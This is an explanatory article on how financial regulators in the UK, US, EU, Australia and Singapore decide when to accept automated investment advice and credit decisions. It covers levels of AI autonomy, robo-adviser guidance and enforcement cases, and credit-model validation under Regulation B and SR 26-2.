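# How financial regulators decide when to accept automated advice and credit decisions

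## What does a regulator accept when it lets a machine advise or lend?

Financial regulation is the law and supervision that governs banks, lenders, insurers, investment firms and advisers. Much of it dates from a time when a person gave the advice or judged the loan, and regulators could put duties on that person and their employer. Software now does a good part of this work. Lenders have scored applicants with statistical models for decades, and online services have used algorithms to choose investment portfolios since about 2010. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can discuss almost any question about money in ordinary words. Regulators have to decide how much these systems may do without a person checking each case, and what evidence to require.

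### Advice, guidance and credit decisions

Personal financial advice is a recommendation to a particular person about a financial product or decision, based on that person's circumstances. If a firm looks at a customer's age, savings and debts and then tells her to move an old workplace pension into a certain fund, it is giving advice. Guidance explains options without recommending one to a particular person. A web page that compares taking a pension as cash with buying a guaranteed income is guidance. In an automated credit decision, a system grants, refuses or prices a loan without a person judging the case. Many people have received such a decision within a minute of applying for a credit card online.

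The distinction between advice and guidance has legal consequences. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, distinguishes the two for authorised firms by whether the firm makes a "personal recommendation". Under the definition in the FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions*, a firm does so when it either presents an investment as suitable for the customer or takes the customer's circumstances into account in recommending it. The firm may still describe the general merits and drawbacks of a course of action if it does not imply that the course is right for the customer. It may also publish a suggestion to the general public on its website. Anyone who gives investment advice without authorisation generally commits an offence.

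### Authorising firms, approving systems, supervising results

A regulator can accept automated advice or lending in three ways. It can authorise a firm to carry on a type of business after checking the people who run it, its finances and its controls. It can approve a specific version of a system after examining it before anyone uses it. Or it can supervise results, by monitoring what happens to customers and making the firm change its practices, pay compensation or stop if they are harmed.

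Financial regulators mostly authorise firms and supervise results, and they seldom approve the systems firms use. One exception is that a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own credit-risk models to set its capital, but the aim there is to keep the bank solvent, not to protect the applicant. An authorised advice firm that replaces its old software with a language model does not generally need the regulator to approve the new software. The firm decides whether to use it, keeps the duties it had before, and is responsible for whatever the software tells customers.

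The FCA's board recently asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study what AI would do to retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), known as the Mills Review, found the existing framework broadly sound because the law regulates the activity, whatever technology the firm uses. The law firm Freshfields, in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), notes that the review proposes no AI-specific regulation. The FCA had already said that it would rely on existing frameworks rather than add rules for AI. The FCA does help firms with testing, and Mills wants more of that help. He also wants a fresh look at the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not.

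Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities markets and the larger investment advisers. Three banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) supervise banks, including the models they use for lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer credit law. The European Union has separate authorities for banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions. They write common standards that national regulators mostly apply. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the central bank and the financial regulator.

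### How far the person steps back

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each of an automated system's outputs before it takes effect. "Human oversight" is broader and covers any arrangement by which people monitor the system and can correct or stop it. An underwriter who signs off every loan is in the loop. A credit committee can exercise oversight without reviewing individual applications if it reads the monthly refusal and default figures and can switch the model off.

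Neither guarantees much by itself. A person assigned to review a model's output may do little more than sign off on it. Mills warns that review weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model.

For finer distinctions, Mills uses the five-level "autonomy spectrum" from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the role left to the user. An AI agent here is software that acts in some environment, for example by clicking through a website or running code. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back through the car industry's levels of driving automation to a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment.

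At level 1 the human is an operator and the AI helps on demand. Mills's example is a tool that summarises product terms. At level 2 the human is a collaborator who plans and acts with the AI, as when a customer and a system compare savings accounts and refine the comparison. At level 3 the human is a consultant. The AI takes the lead, for example by building a plan for switching products, and asks for the customer's preferences. At level 4 the human is an approver who signs off an application or transfer that the AI has prepared. At level 5 the human is an observer, and the AI acts within limits agreed in advance and keeps a log for later review.

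Two invented cases show what changes from level to level. In one, a 58-year-old woman with three old workplace pensions wants to know whether to combine them. In the other, a self-employed man applies to a lender for £9,000 to buy a car.

| Human's role | The pension question | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The system explains exit charges when she asks. She does the comparing. | The system summarises his bank statements. An underwriter works out what he can afford and decides. |
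| 2. Collaborator | She and the system draw up a table of charges and benefits, and each adds to it. | Underwriter and system build the affordability calculation together. The underwriter corrects an income figure. |
| 3. Consultant | The system proposes merging two pensions and leaving the third, after asking when she wants to retire. | The system proposes lending £6,000, and asks the underwriter how to treat his irregular income. |
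| 4. Approver | The system fills in the transfer forms. She authorises the transfer. | The system prepares the offer. The underwriter approves it before it goes out. |
| 5. Observer | The system moves and reinvests her pensions within limits she has set. She reads the log. | The system grants, prices or refuses the loan. Staff watch refusal and default rates. |

Mills uses the same five words for the person in the pension column, who is the customer, and the person in the loan column, who works for the firm. The difference matters because a customer who presses "approve" on a pension transfer may know less about it than anyone else involved, whereas an adviser or underwriter should have the training to object. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so user approval doesn't necessarily involve a person.

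The levels also do not match the law. At level 3 the woman still makes the decision herself, but a proposal to merge two particular pensions because of her retirement date looks very much like personal advice, so the legal duties can begin well before the machine acts.

Ordinary consumer loans did not move up through these levels, and many have been in the bottom row for years. Mills therefore separates autonomy from automation. If a lender already assesses applications automatically and adds a newer AI model, the human role hardly changes, though people's ability to explain or predict the decisions may change. Mills does expect movement between levels in small-business and specialist lending, where underwriters still judge cases, and gives as a level 3 example an AI that recommends decisions while underwriters guide the unusual ones.

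Mills's version of the scale also gives people a little more power than the original by Feng and colleagues. In the original, the level 3 user gives feedback but may be unable to take over, and the level 5 user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In Mills's version, the human at level 3 makes the decisions, and the observer at level 5 steps in when the system goes outside its limits. A firm that reports a "level 5" system would need to say which version it is using.

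The original paper's most useful argument for a regulator is probably that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same model can run at level 2 or level 5, depending on when its developer makes it stop and ask. A very capable system therefore need not be highly autonomous, and a regulator could limit its level of autonomy without judging the model's intelligence. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", for which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may run with given tools and in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. This would mean approving a system, which financial regulators seldom do.

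Most firms are cautious for now. Mills found that early deployments mostly keep staff as operators or collaborators. He expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first and to keep stronger controls on actions that are costly or hard to undo.

### The advice gap

The pressure to go further comes largely from the number of people who get no advice. Mills says about 9% of UK consumers take traditional regulated advice. The figure comes from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), in which 8.6% of adults, or 4.6 million people, had received regulated advice on investments, pensions or retirement planning in the previous 12 months. "Traditional" is slightly inaccurate, since the 8.6% includes people who used automated advice (1.5% of all adults). The share has grown unevenly from 6.2% in 2017, and was 19% among people who own their home outright and 3% among renters. Free guidance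 reaches more people, and 17% of adults recalled using a government-backed service. The UK has also introduced "targeted support", which lets authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of similar customers rather than give advice fitted to one person.

Meanwhile people have begun to ask chatbots. Mills reports that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. The survey behind that figure, Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, asked a slightly broader question. It asked 5,026 people online in April 2026 how far tools like ChatGPT provide "reliable financial information or advice", and 26% called them completely or somewhat reliable. That could include people who trust a chatbot to explain what an annuity is but would never let it choose one. The 26% is also not comparable with the 9% who use advisers, because it measures opinion rather than use.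 Among people who manage any part of their finances, 16% had AI help with at least one task, mostly to summarise or explain things.

People are less willing to use an AI the more it does for them. In the same survey, 36% would use one that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations, 30% would use one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% would use one that acted alone on preset goals, still a large share for a service that barely exists.

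Many of them misunderstand how they are protected. Only 40% of Yonder/FCA's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they were protected. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports similar confusion in a smaller survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them. In that survey, 56% trusted AI tools, and 44% wrongly thought that regulation covered AI-generated financial information. Delaying automated advice from authorised firms therefore has risks too, because some of these people will go without advice and others will ask a chatbot that no regulator has authorised.

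### What "reliable enough" can mean

Whether such people would be better off with a machine depends on how reliable it is. "Reliable" can mean at least three things here: accurate on average, consistent across similar cases, or limited in the damage it does in the worst cases. A system may do well on one of these and badly on another.

A system that answers 80% of pension questions correctly on average might get the same 80 out of 100 right on every run, or it might get each question right in four runs out of five. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the result over all tasks. The system scores 1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

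A perfect consistency score doesn't prove that a system is fair. If the 20 questions that the steady system always gets wrong all come from self-employed people, its consistency is part of the problem. Repeating an identical question is also an easier test than real use, because two customers in the same position will describe it in different words. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness to rewording as a separate property and measure how much of its accuracy a system keeps when someone rephrases the request. This matters to a regulated firm because, as Mills notes, it may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

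The worst failures need their own measure because averages hide them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern for AI agents, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A wrong figure for an exit charge is a nuisance, but advice to give up a guaranteed pension income may be impossible to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score so that good behaviour 99% of the time cannot hide a disaster in the remaining 1%. But a system that does the gravest harm (severity 1) in 1% of cases gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does slight harm (severity 0.25) in 4% of cases, so a regulator would want to see the probability and severity separately.

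In a February 2026 paper, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over a span of 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but their reliability would need separate testing.

Lending and advice also differ in which meaning counts most. A lender makes thousands of loans and can stay profitable despite a known rate of error, but an applicant it wrongly refuses cannot spread the mistake in the same way. Advisers must meet a suitability requirement, which means each recommendation must fit the client's needs, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. They owe this duty to each client, so a good average does not satisfy it. The woman with three pensions has no others to fall back on. If she is an approver, she has a chance to catch a ruinous transfer before it happens, provided she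 reads and understands the form. If she is an observer, she can learn of the transfer from the log only afterwards, so her protection has to come from limits set beforehand, such as a cap on the sum or a ban on irreversible transfers.

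## How did robo-advisers come to advise without a person?

A robo-adviser is a service that uses an algorithm to give investment advice or manage a portfolio, with little or no human contact. Regulators needed very little new law to let these services recommend investments to the public without an employee reviewing each case. They applied the adviser's existing duties to the firm that offers the software, then issued guidance explaining how a firm without human advisers could meet them.

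Australian law is the most explicit about who is responsible when no person gives the advice. The Corporations Act allows a computer program to give personal advice and, where no individual is involved in giving it, places an adviser's duties on whoever offers the program. That provider must act in the client's best interests, just as a human adviser must, according to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission's guide RG 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). In the United States, robo-advisers typically register with the SEC as investment advisers and owe clients the same fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the client's interests first) as other registered advisers. The EU's suitability rules also cover automated advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) revised its guidelines on those rules in 2018, partly because robo-advice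 was spreading, according to ESMA's *Final Report* (2022).

Singapore went a little further by easing entry for newcomers. A firm that manages money for the public there normally needs a corporate track record, which a start-up cannot have. Under guidelines that MAS issued in October 2018, a digital adviser could get a licence without one if it met safeguards that included having directors and senior managers with relevant experience, as Fintech News Singapore's *MAS issues guidelines to facilitate provision of digital advisory services* reports. At the consultation stage, FST Media also listed requirements that the firm offer only diversified portfolios of non-complex assets and undergo an independent audit within a year of starting.

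### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

*MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) describes the usual sequence. The client enters an amount and answers questions about her risk tolerance, her objectives and how long she plans to invest. An algorithm uses the answers to recommend a portfolio. If she accepts it, the service may send the orders straight to a broker. When market movements later push the portfolio away from its intended mix, the software rebalances it, trading to restore that mix. On the Mills Review's autonomy spectrum, the client is an approver when she accepts the portfolio and an observer from then on.

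The algorithm can be very simple. A hypothetical service might ask five questions, each with four possible answers worth 0 to 3 points. It would then add up the points and look up the total in a table of model portfolios.

| Total score | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4–6 | 40% | 60% |
| 7–9 | 60% | 40% |
| 10–12 | 80% | 20% |
| 13–15 | 90% | 10% |

Hannah is 41 and has $40,000 to invest. A robo-adviser scores her answers to five questions. She will not need the money for more than ten years (3 points), her job is fairly secure (2), the sum is about a third of her savings (2), and she has owned a fund once before (1). Asked what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth, she says she would do nothing (2). Her total is 10, so the service puts $32,000 into shares and $8,000 into bonds. If she had said she would sell some of her holdings (1), her total would have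 been 9 and the service would have put only $24,000 into shares, a difference of $8,000 based on one guess about her own reaction. If shares then fell by 30% and bonds held their value, she would lose $9,600 with the first portfolio and $7,200 with the second.

After that drop, shares make up about 74% of the first portfolio. A service that rebalances whenever the mix drifts by more than five percentage points would now sell $1,920 of bonds and buy shares with the money. This trade follows from the decision to keep a fixed mix, but it may alarm a client who has just seen her savings shrink.

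Fixed rules like these are easy to test. Five questions with four answers each give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible questionnaires, and a computer can run all of them in seconds. The firm can check that each one leads to the portfolio in the table, and that a more cautious answer never leads to a riskier portfolio. It can also find design mistakes. For example, a client who needs her money within two years scores 0 on the first question, but bold answers to the other four can still give her 10 points or more, which puts 80% of her portfolio in shares. This happens in 15 of the 256 questionnaires that start with "within two years", and the firm can add a rule to prevent it.

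Real services may ask more questions, and twenty like these would give about 1.1 trillion combinations of answers. But because the rule only adds points, a tester can work out the result for every client by checking each question's points and the edges of each band separately. The software also gives the same output whenever it gets the same answers, so it would score a perfect 1 on the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues.

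But such a test only checks whether the code follows the firm's rules, and the rules may be bad. Suppose Hannah also owes $15,000 on credit cards at 22% interest, which costs her $3,300 a year. She should almost certainly pay that off before she buys shares. None of the five questions is about debt, so the service passes all 1,024 tests and still gives her poor advice.

### What regulators asked for

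Much of the guidance on robo-advisers is about the questions they ask clients. The SEC's staff published their guidance in February 2017, and Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints it. The staff had noticed that some services recommended a portfolio based on a client's age, income and financial goals, that some questionnaires gave clients no chance to explain their answers, and that there might be nobody to ask follow-up questions. They suggested that firms consider whether the questions gather enough information to support suitable advice, whether clients can understand them, and whether the software flags contradictory answers.

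ASIC was more concrete about which clients a service should turn away. If a tool gives investment advice without considering mortgages, ASIC expects it to tell clients so and ask whether they would like advice about repaying theirs. Clients who say yes have to leave the tool, because it cannot give that advice. ASIC added that it was more likely to scrutinise a service that gives every client a recommendation. MAS wanted services to use "knock-out questions" to remove, for example, people who say they cannot afford to lose the money they invest.

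ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services) rule out making the client responsible for the choice. A firm should not suggest that the client decides what is suitable or make her confirm that a product suits her, and a disclaimer does not change the firm's responsibility.

Regulators also wanted clients to understand the service they were using. The SEC staff's list of possible disclosures included that an algorithm manages the account, the algorithm's assumptions and limits, when the firm would override it, and how much people are involved. For example, a firm might disclose that employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. The staff also mentioned the risk that the algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions, as in Hannah's case. ESMA wants firms to explain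 whether and how a client can reach a person.

ASIC's list is the most detailed on testing. The firm should document the algorithm's purpose and design, write a test plan, test thoroughly before the first client gets advice and regularly afterwards, and keep records of every change for seven years. If it finds an error likely to cause a loss or a breach of the law, it should stop giving advice until it has fixed the error. It should then trace the clients who received bad advice and compensate those who lost money. ESMA's list repeats most of the points on documentation, testing and suspension, in places nearly word for word. Unlike ASIC's, it also applies when a human adviser talks to the client and uses an automated tool to assess suitability.

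The power to suspend matters because a flawed algorithm may harm every client whose answers lead to the flaw, whereas a human adviser's mistake harms only her own clients. ASIC warned firms that an insurer might treat all the resulting losses as a single claim, so a policy that seems more than enough for one client's losses could be far too small for ten thousand. Lawyers quoted in Money Management, an Australian trade publication, point out that a firm that bought its tool from a developer may be able to claim against the developer, depending on the contract and the cause of the fault.

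The regulators differ on who must understand the algorithm.

| Regulator | Who must understand it | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff (US) | They name no particular person. A chief compliance officer must know the law on advisers. | The firm should consider written procedures for testing the code before use and monitoring it afterwards. |
| ASIC (Australia) | At least one person must understand its rationale, risks and rules, but need not read the code. | The firm tests it, and a suitably qualified person reviews a sample of the advice. |
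| MAS (Singapore) | The firm must employ people able to develop and review the method. The board and senior managers are ultimately responsible. | The firm tests it before launch and when it makes changes, using hypothetical clients. |
| ESMA (EU) | Staff who help to define the tool must understand its rationale, risks and rules, and be able to review its advice. | The firm tests and monitors it regularly, and someone signs off that it has done so. |

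ASIC also requires at least one of the firm's responsible managers to meet the training standards for human advisers. But it allows one person to understand the algorithm and another to review the advice. A firm could therefore comply with one employee who knows the software and another who can judge the advice, and would then depend on the two of them talking to each other.

In one of ASIC's examples, a licensed firm hires "Company A" to build its whole advice platform, including the algorithm. Company A does not need a licence because it does not advise anyone. The licensed firm is responsible for the advice and must understand the reasoning behind the algorithm, even though Company A wrote it.

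Under all of this guidance, the firm, not the regulator, tests the algorithm. The regulator may look at the records when it grants a licence, inspects the firm or investigates a complaint. The audit proposed in Singapore would have brought in an outsider, but only for new firms without a track record and only after they had started to serve clients. The guidance varies in force. The SEC's staff offered suggestions and accepted that firms might meet their duties in other ways. ASIC says a firm that ignores its expectations is more likely to face further inquiries. ESMA addresses its guidance to national regulators as well as firms, and a national regulator that does not comply must explain why.

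### What supervisors found

The FCA reviewed ten British firms. Seven managed portfolios online continuously and together made up over half of that market, and the other three gave one-off, fully automated advice. *Automated investment services* reports the findings, which are mostly about what firms asked and told their clients. Some of the portfolio managers never asked about a client's knowledge or experience, because they thought their service suited everyone. Some of the advice services relied on assumptions about their clients and gathered too little information about debts and other outgoings, which is the fault in Hannah's questionnaire. Most of the portfolio managers could not show that their information about existing clients was up to date, and most described their services and fees unclearly.

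The FCA also found problems in how people interacted with the software. Some clients could ignore the automated advice and buy something else without any warning, and it was then unclear whether the firm had advised the purchase. Sometimes a human adviser intervened in the automated process without recording it, which made it harder for the firm to show that its advice was suitable.

The FCA sent the firms feedback letters, and many of them made significant changes to their disclosures and suitability checks. The review is good evidence that early firms had weak procedures, but it does not show how much harm resulted, because the FCA did not say how many clients had ended up in unsuitable portfolios.

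American regulators have penalized robo-advisers, and two of the cases concern tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. The software usually buys something similar so that the client stays invested. The tax benefit shrinks if the sale counts as a "wash sale", which FindKnowDo's *Robo-Advisers Settle SEC Charges for False Statements and Misleading Advertising* describes as selling a security at a loss and buying the same or an identical one within 30 days.

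Wealthfront, a Californian robo-adviser with over $11 billion of client money, told clients in its tax-loss service that it would monitor their accounts for trades that might trigger wash sales, but it did not. The SEC (2018) found that wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts over more than three years, and fined Wealthfront $250,000. According to InvestmentNews, Wealthfront replied that wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses it had harvested between 2014 and 2016. Both figures can be right, because the SEC counted every account with at least one wash sale, while Wealthfront measured the share of total losses involved. Clients probably lost little on average, but they had relied on Wealthfront to do the monitoring it promised.

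On the same day, the SEC fined a much smaller firm, Hedgeable, $80,000. Hedgeable had published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but had included less than 4% of its client accounts, and those had done better than average. The two cases were the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

The largest case involved Charles Schwab, one of the biggest American brokers, which advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory or hidden fees. The service kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out, keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab told clients that it set the amount of cash through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab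 set the amount to make money for itself, and its own analyses had shown that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients worse off for the same amount of risk. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) adds that Schwab meant the cash to make up for the advisory fee it didn't charge.

A few weeks before the launch, Schwab's draft marketing material disclosed both the fixed cash levels and the possible conflict of interest, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Brings Action Against Investment Advisers For Allegedly Misleading Robo-Adviser Clients*. Then two articles criticised robo-advisers for holding cash, and the SEC alleged that Schwab's leaders had the material rewritten less clearly. Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million, made up of about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted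 nor denied the findings.

In the last case, the SEC (2023) charged Betterment, another large robo-adviser, over its tax-loss harvesting service between 2016 and 2019. Betterment had told clients that it scanned their accounts every day, then switched to every other day, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). Bloomberg Tax's *Betterment to Pay SEC $9 Million to Settle Tax Harvesting Case* (2023) also describes an undisclosed programming constraint that affected some clients and two coding errors that stopped the software from harvesting losses for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, an average of at most about $160 each, and Betterment's $9 million penalty was more than twice the total loss.

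### Which faults were in the algorithm?

Two of Betterment's faults were coding errors. The software did not do what its designers intended, and the kind of testing that ASIC and ESMA describe might have caught the errors. The other faults were in what Betterment told clients. A firm can lawfully scan accounts every other day, for example, if it tells clients that it does.

Wealthfront's failure to run the check was a gap in how it operated the service, but the SEC's complaint was that the firm had promised to run it. Schwab's software seems to have worked as intended, holding the amount of cash that the company had chosen. Testing the code against its specification would not have revealed the fault, because Schwab had written the fault into the specification for its own benefit.

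The Schwab case also shows that requiring someone at the firm to understand the algorithm can do little to help. People at Schwab understood it well enough to calculate what the cash would cost clients, but they had no reason to act on the answer that outweighed the revenue. Schwab's settlement was about twenty times Betterment's penalty, so in this small sample the conflict of interest cost far more than the bugs.

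The American cases probably reflect what the SEC can prove more than how often the advice was wrong, and they don't show that robo-advisers' portfolios were otherwise sound. A false statement is much easier to prove than a bad portfolio. An investigator can compare what Wealthfront promised with its trading records, but a firm can defend almost any mix of shares and bonds with some theory of investment. The FCA's review, which did look at suitability, found plenty to criticise.

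### The American position in 2026

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics", a term that covered most technology a firm might use to steer investors' behaviour. A firm whose technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure would not have been enough. The rule would have gone further than the Schwab case, which concerned what Schwab failed to tell its clients. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with other unfinished rules, and registered advisers that use AI still have the same general duties as before.

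Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, has since spoken in favour of AI. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, he imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of companies' documents and recommends how an adviser should vote its clients' shares. He said that people would need to review the output, and that AI done right "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". Daly was speaking for himself, and about shareholder votes. The SEC has never asked robo-advisers to have a person review every recommendation to a retail client, and most would have to close if it did.

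By October 2026 he had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), a trade guide. For a registered firm this is consistent with how the SEC has treated robo-advisers since 2017, when its staff told them that the ordinary duties applied and left them to work out how to comply. (Whether the maker of a general chatbot has to register at all is a separate matter.)

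Complying may be harder for firms that use language models. Hannah's robo-adviser used a questionnaire with 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the firm could test them all before it took on a client. If the firm instead lets her describe her situation to a language model in her own words, it still has to make sure the advice is suitable, but it can no longer list every case it needs to test.

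## How do regulators judge whether a credit model can be relied on?

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A firm could check Hannah's robo-adviser against a table of intended answers, but a lender has no such table for its credit model. The lender learns whether a prediction was accurate only when the borrower repays or defaults, which can take years, and one loan is little evidence of how well the model works. A Federal Reserve report to Congress set any method of judging credit risk, human or statistical, the modest goal of separating people who are more likely to repay from those who are less likely. A method that meets this goal will still give high ratings to some borrowers who default and low ratings to some who would have paid on time.

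Regulators therefore care about how a model performs over many loans, and mostly they leave the lender to do the testing.

### The test in Regulation B

American law has long had its own definition of a sound credit scoring system. It is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. According to eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the government's online edition of the rules, a system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

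1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
3. The developer used accepted statistical principles and methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep its predictive ability.

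The Federal Reserve (2010) calls a credit model that meets the regulatory conditions a "validated system". Meeting them only allows the lender to use an applicant's age as a predictive variable. Any other system counts as "judgmental", even if it runs entirely on software, and a lender using one may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. Lenders may not use race, sex or religion as variables in either kind of system, however well these predict default.

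Even a validated system must not penalize applicants aged 62 or over for their age. If a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 to those aged 30 to 49 and 25 to those aged 50 to 61, it must give at least 25 to those aged 62 or over, even if the lender's records show that they default more often than people in their fifties.

A lender whose model fails the four conditions can keep using the model if the lender follows the stricter rule on age. The lender itself judges whether the model meets the conditions. No agency certifies this, and an examiner or a court may later disagree with the lender.

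A lender can also buy a scoring system or build one from other lenders' data. It must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this check no longer qualifies for that lender, though it may still qualify for another. For example, a scorecard built on a national bank's credit card customers might work badly for a small lender whose borrowers are mostly farmers.

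Regulation B sets no timetable for revalidation. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, suggests two ways to do it. The lender can compare recent applicants with the people it used to validate the system, to see whether the population has changed, or it can calculate the delinquency rate for each band of scores. Checking each band matters because the total can be right even when the scores don't separate good risks from bad ones. Suppose a model predicts that 20 loans will go bad, made up of 1% of 500 high-scoring loans and 3% of 500 low-scoring loans. If 10 go bad in each band, the total is right even though high-scoring loans went bad as often as low-scoring ones.

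The first condition is hard to meet because a lender has its own repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. For those it refused, it has to estimate how they would have repaid or find out how they repaid other lenders. If it wrongly refuses everyone with an irregular income, like the self-employed man who wanted £9,000 for a car, it may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

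A system can meet all four conditions and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another, because the conditions are about prediction. Regulation B used to address this with an "effects test", which could make a lender liable for using a neutral-looking criterion that fell more heavily on a protected group. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, from the CFPB, explains that the agency has removed that test and stated that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the CFPB also expanded its official interpretations on credit scoring systems, and that some commenters had warned that the rule would weaken protection against discrimination.

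### How a bank validates a model

Regulation B requires lenders to validate a scoring system but gives little detail on how. For banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, gives more. The three banking agencies issued it together in April. A model here is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes a formula that estimates each applicant's chance of default, but not a rule that rejects every applicant under 18. Model risk management is a firm's process for testing, approving, monitoring and limiting the models it relies on. Validation is an independent check that a model is soundly built and performs as intended for its stated use.

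Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which personal-loan customers will default within a year. Reviewers start with its conceptual soundness, which means its design, its assumptions and the choice of data. They might ask why the developers used only loans made between 2021 and 2023, or why frequent changes of address should predict default. Theory may be little help with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables, so the guidance allows reviewers to use other evidence, such as measures of how much each input affects the result or a comparison with another model. The comparison is weaker evidence, since two models trained on similar data can agree and both be wrong.

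In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. Developers can do some of this before launch by testing the model on past borrowers, either ones they left out of the training data or ones from a later period. The later period is usually the harder test, because the economy and the applicants may have changed. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, though the guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to start earlier if it considers safeguards such as limits on the model's use.

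The bank keeps monitoring the model once it is running because the mix of applicants may change. If the bank starts taking applications through car dealers, for example, the new applicants may be younger and more indebted than the ones the developers studied. The bank may then recalibrate the model, rebuild it or add an "overlay", a manual correction to its output.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Standing is probably the hardest of these to secure. People at Schwab knew what the cash would cost clients, but the product still went ahead. A bank's validator needs the authority to delay a profitable launch. The guidance does not require a separate validation department, and it places more weight on the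 rigour of the review than on how the bank is organised.

How thoroughly a bank checks a model depends on the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with the size of the business that relies on it. A model used for $5 billion of loans warrants more checking than one used for $5 million. This makes sense for protecting the bank, but a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when the portfolio is small.

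Many lenders buy their models. The vendor may keep the code and data secret, but under the guidance, the bank should still understand the model's design and check how well it performs on the bank's own business. Banks should also consider models together, since several that share the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

### Thirty defaults instead of twenty

Outcomes analysis often involves judging whether a gap between predicted and actual defaults is due to chance. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 2% default rate for a group of 1,000 loans, or 20 defaults. A year later, 30 borrowers have defaulted. The extra 10 defaults may mean that the model is wrong or that the bank was unlucky.

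If every loan has the same 2% chance of default and the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.43

and the result is this many standard deviations above the prediction:

z = (30 − 20) / 4.43 ≈ 2.26

Under these assumptions, if the model were correct, 30 or more defaults would occur only about 2% of the time. The exact binomial probability is 2.1%, and the normal approximation gives 1.2%. A bank that rejects a prediction when the probability of a result this high is below 5% would reject this one, but a bank with a 1% threshold would not. SR 26-2 lets each bank choose its threshold.

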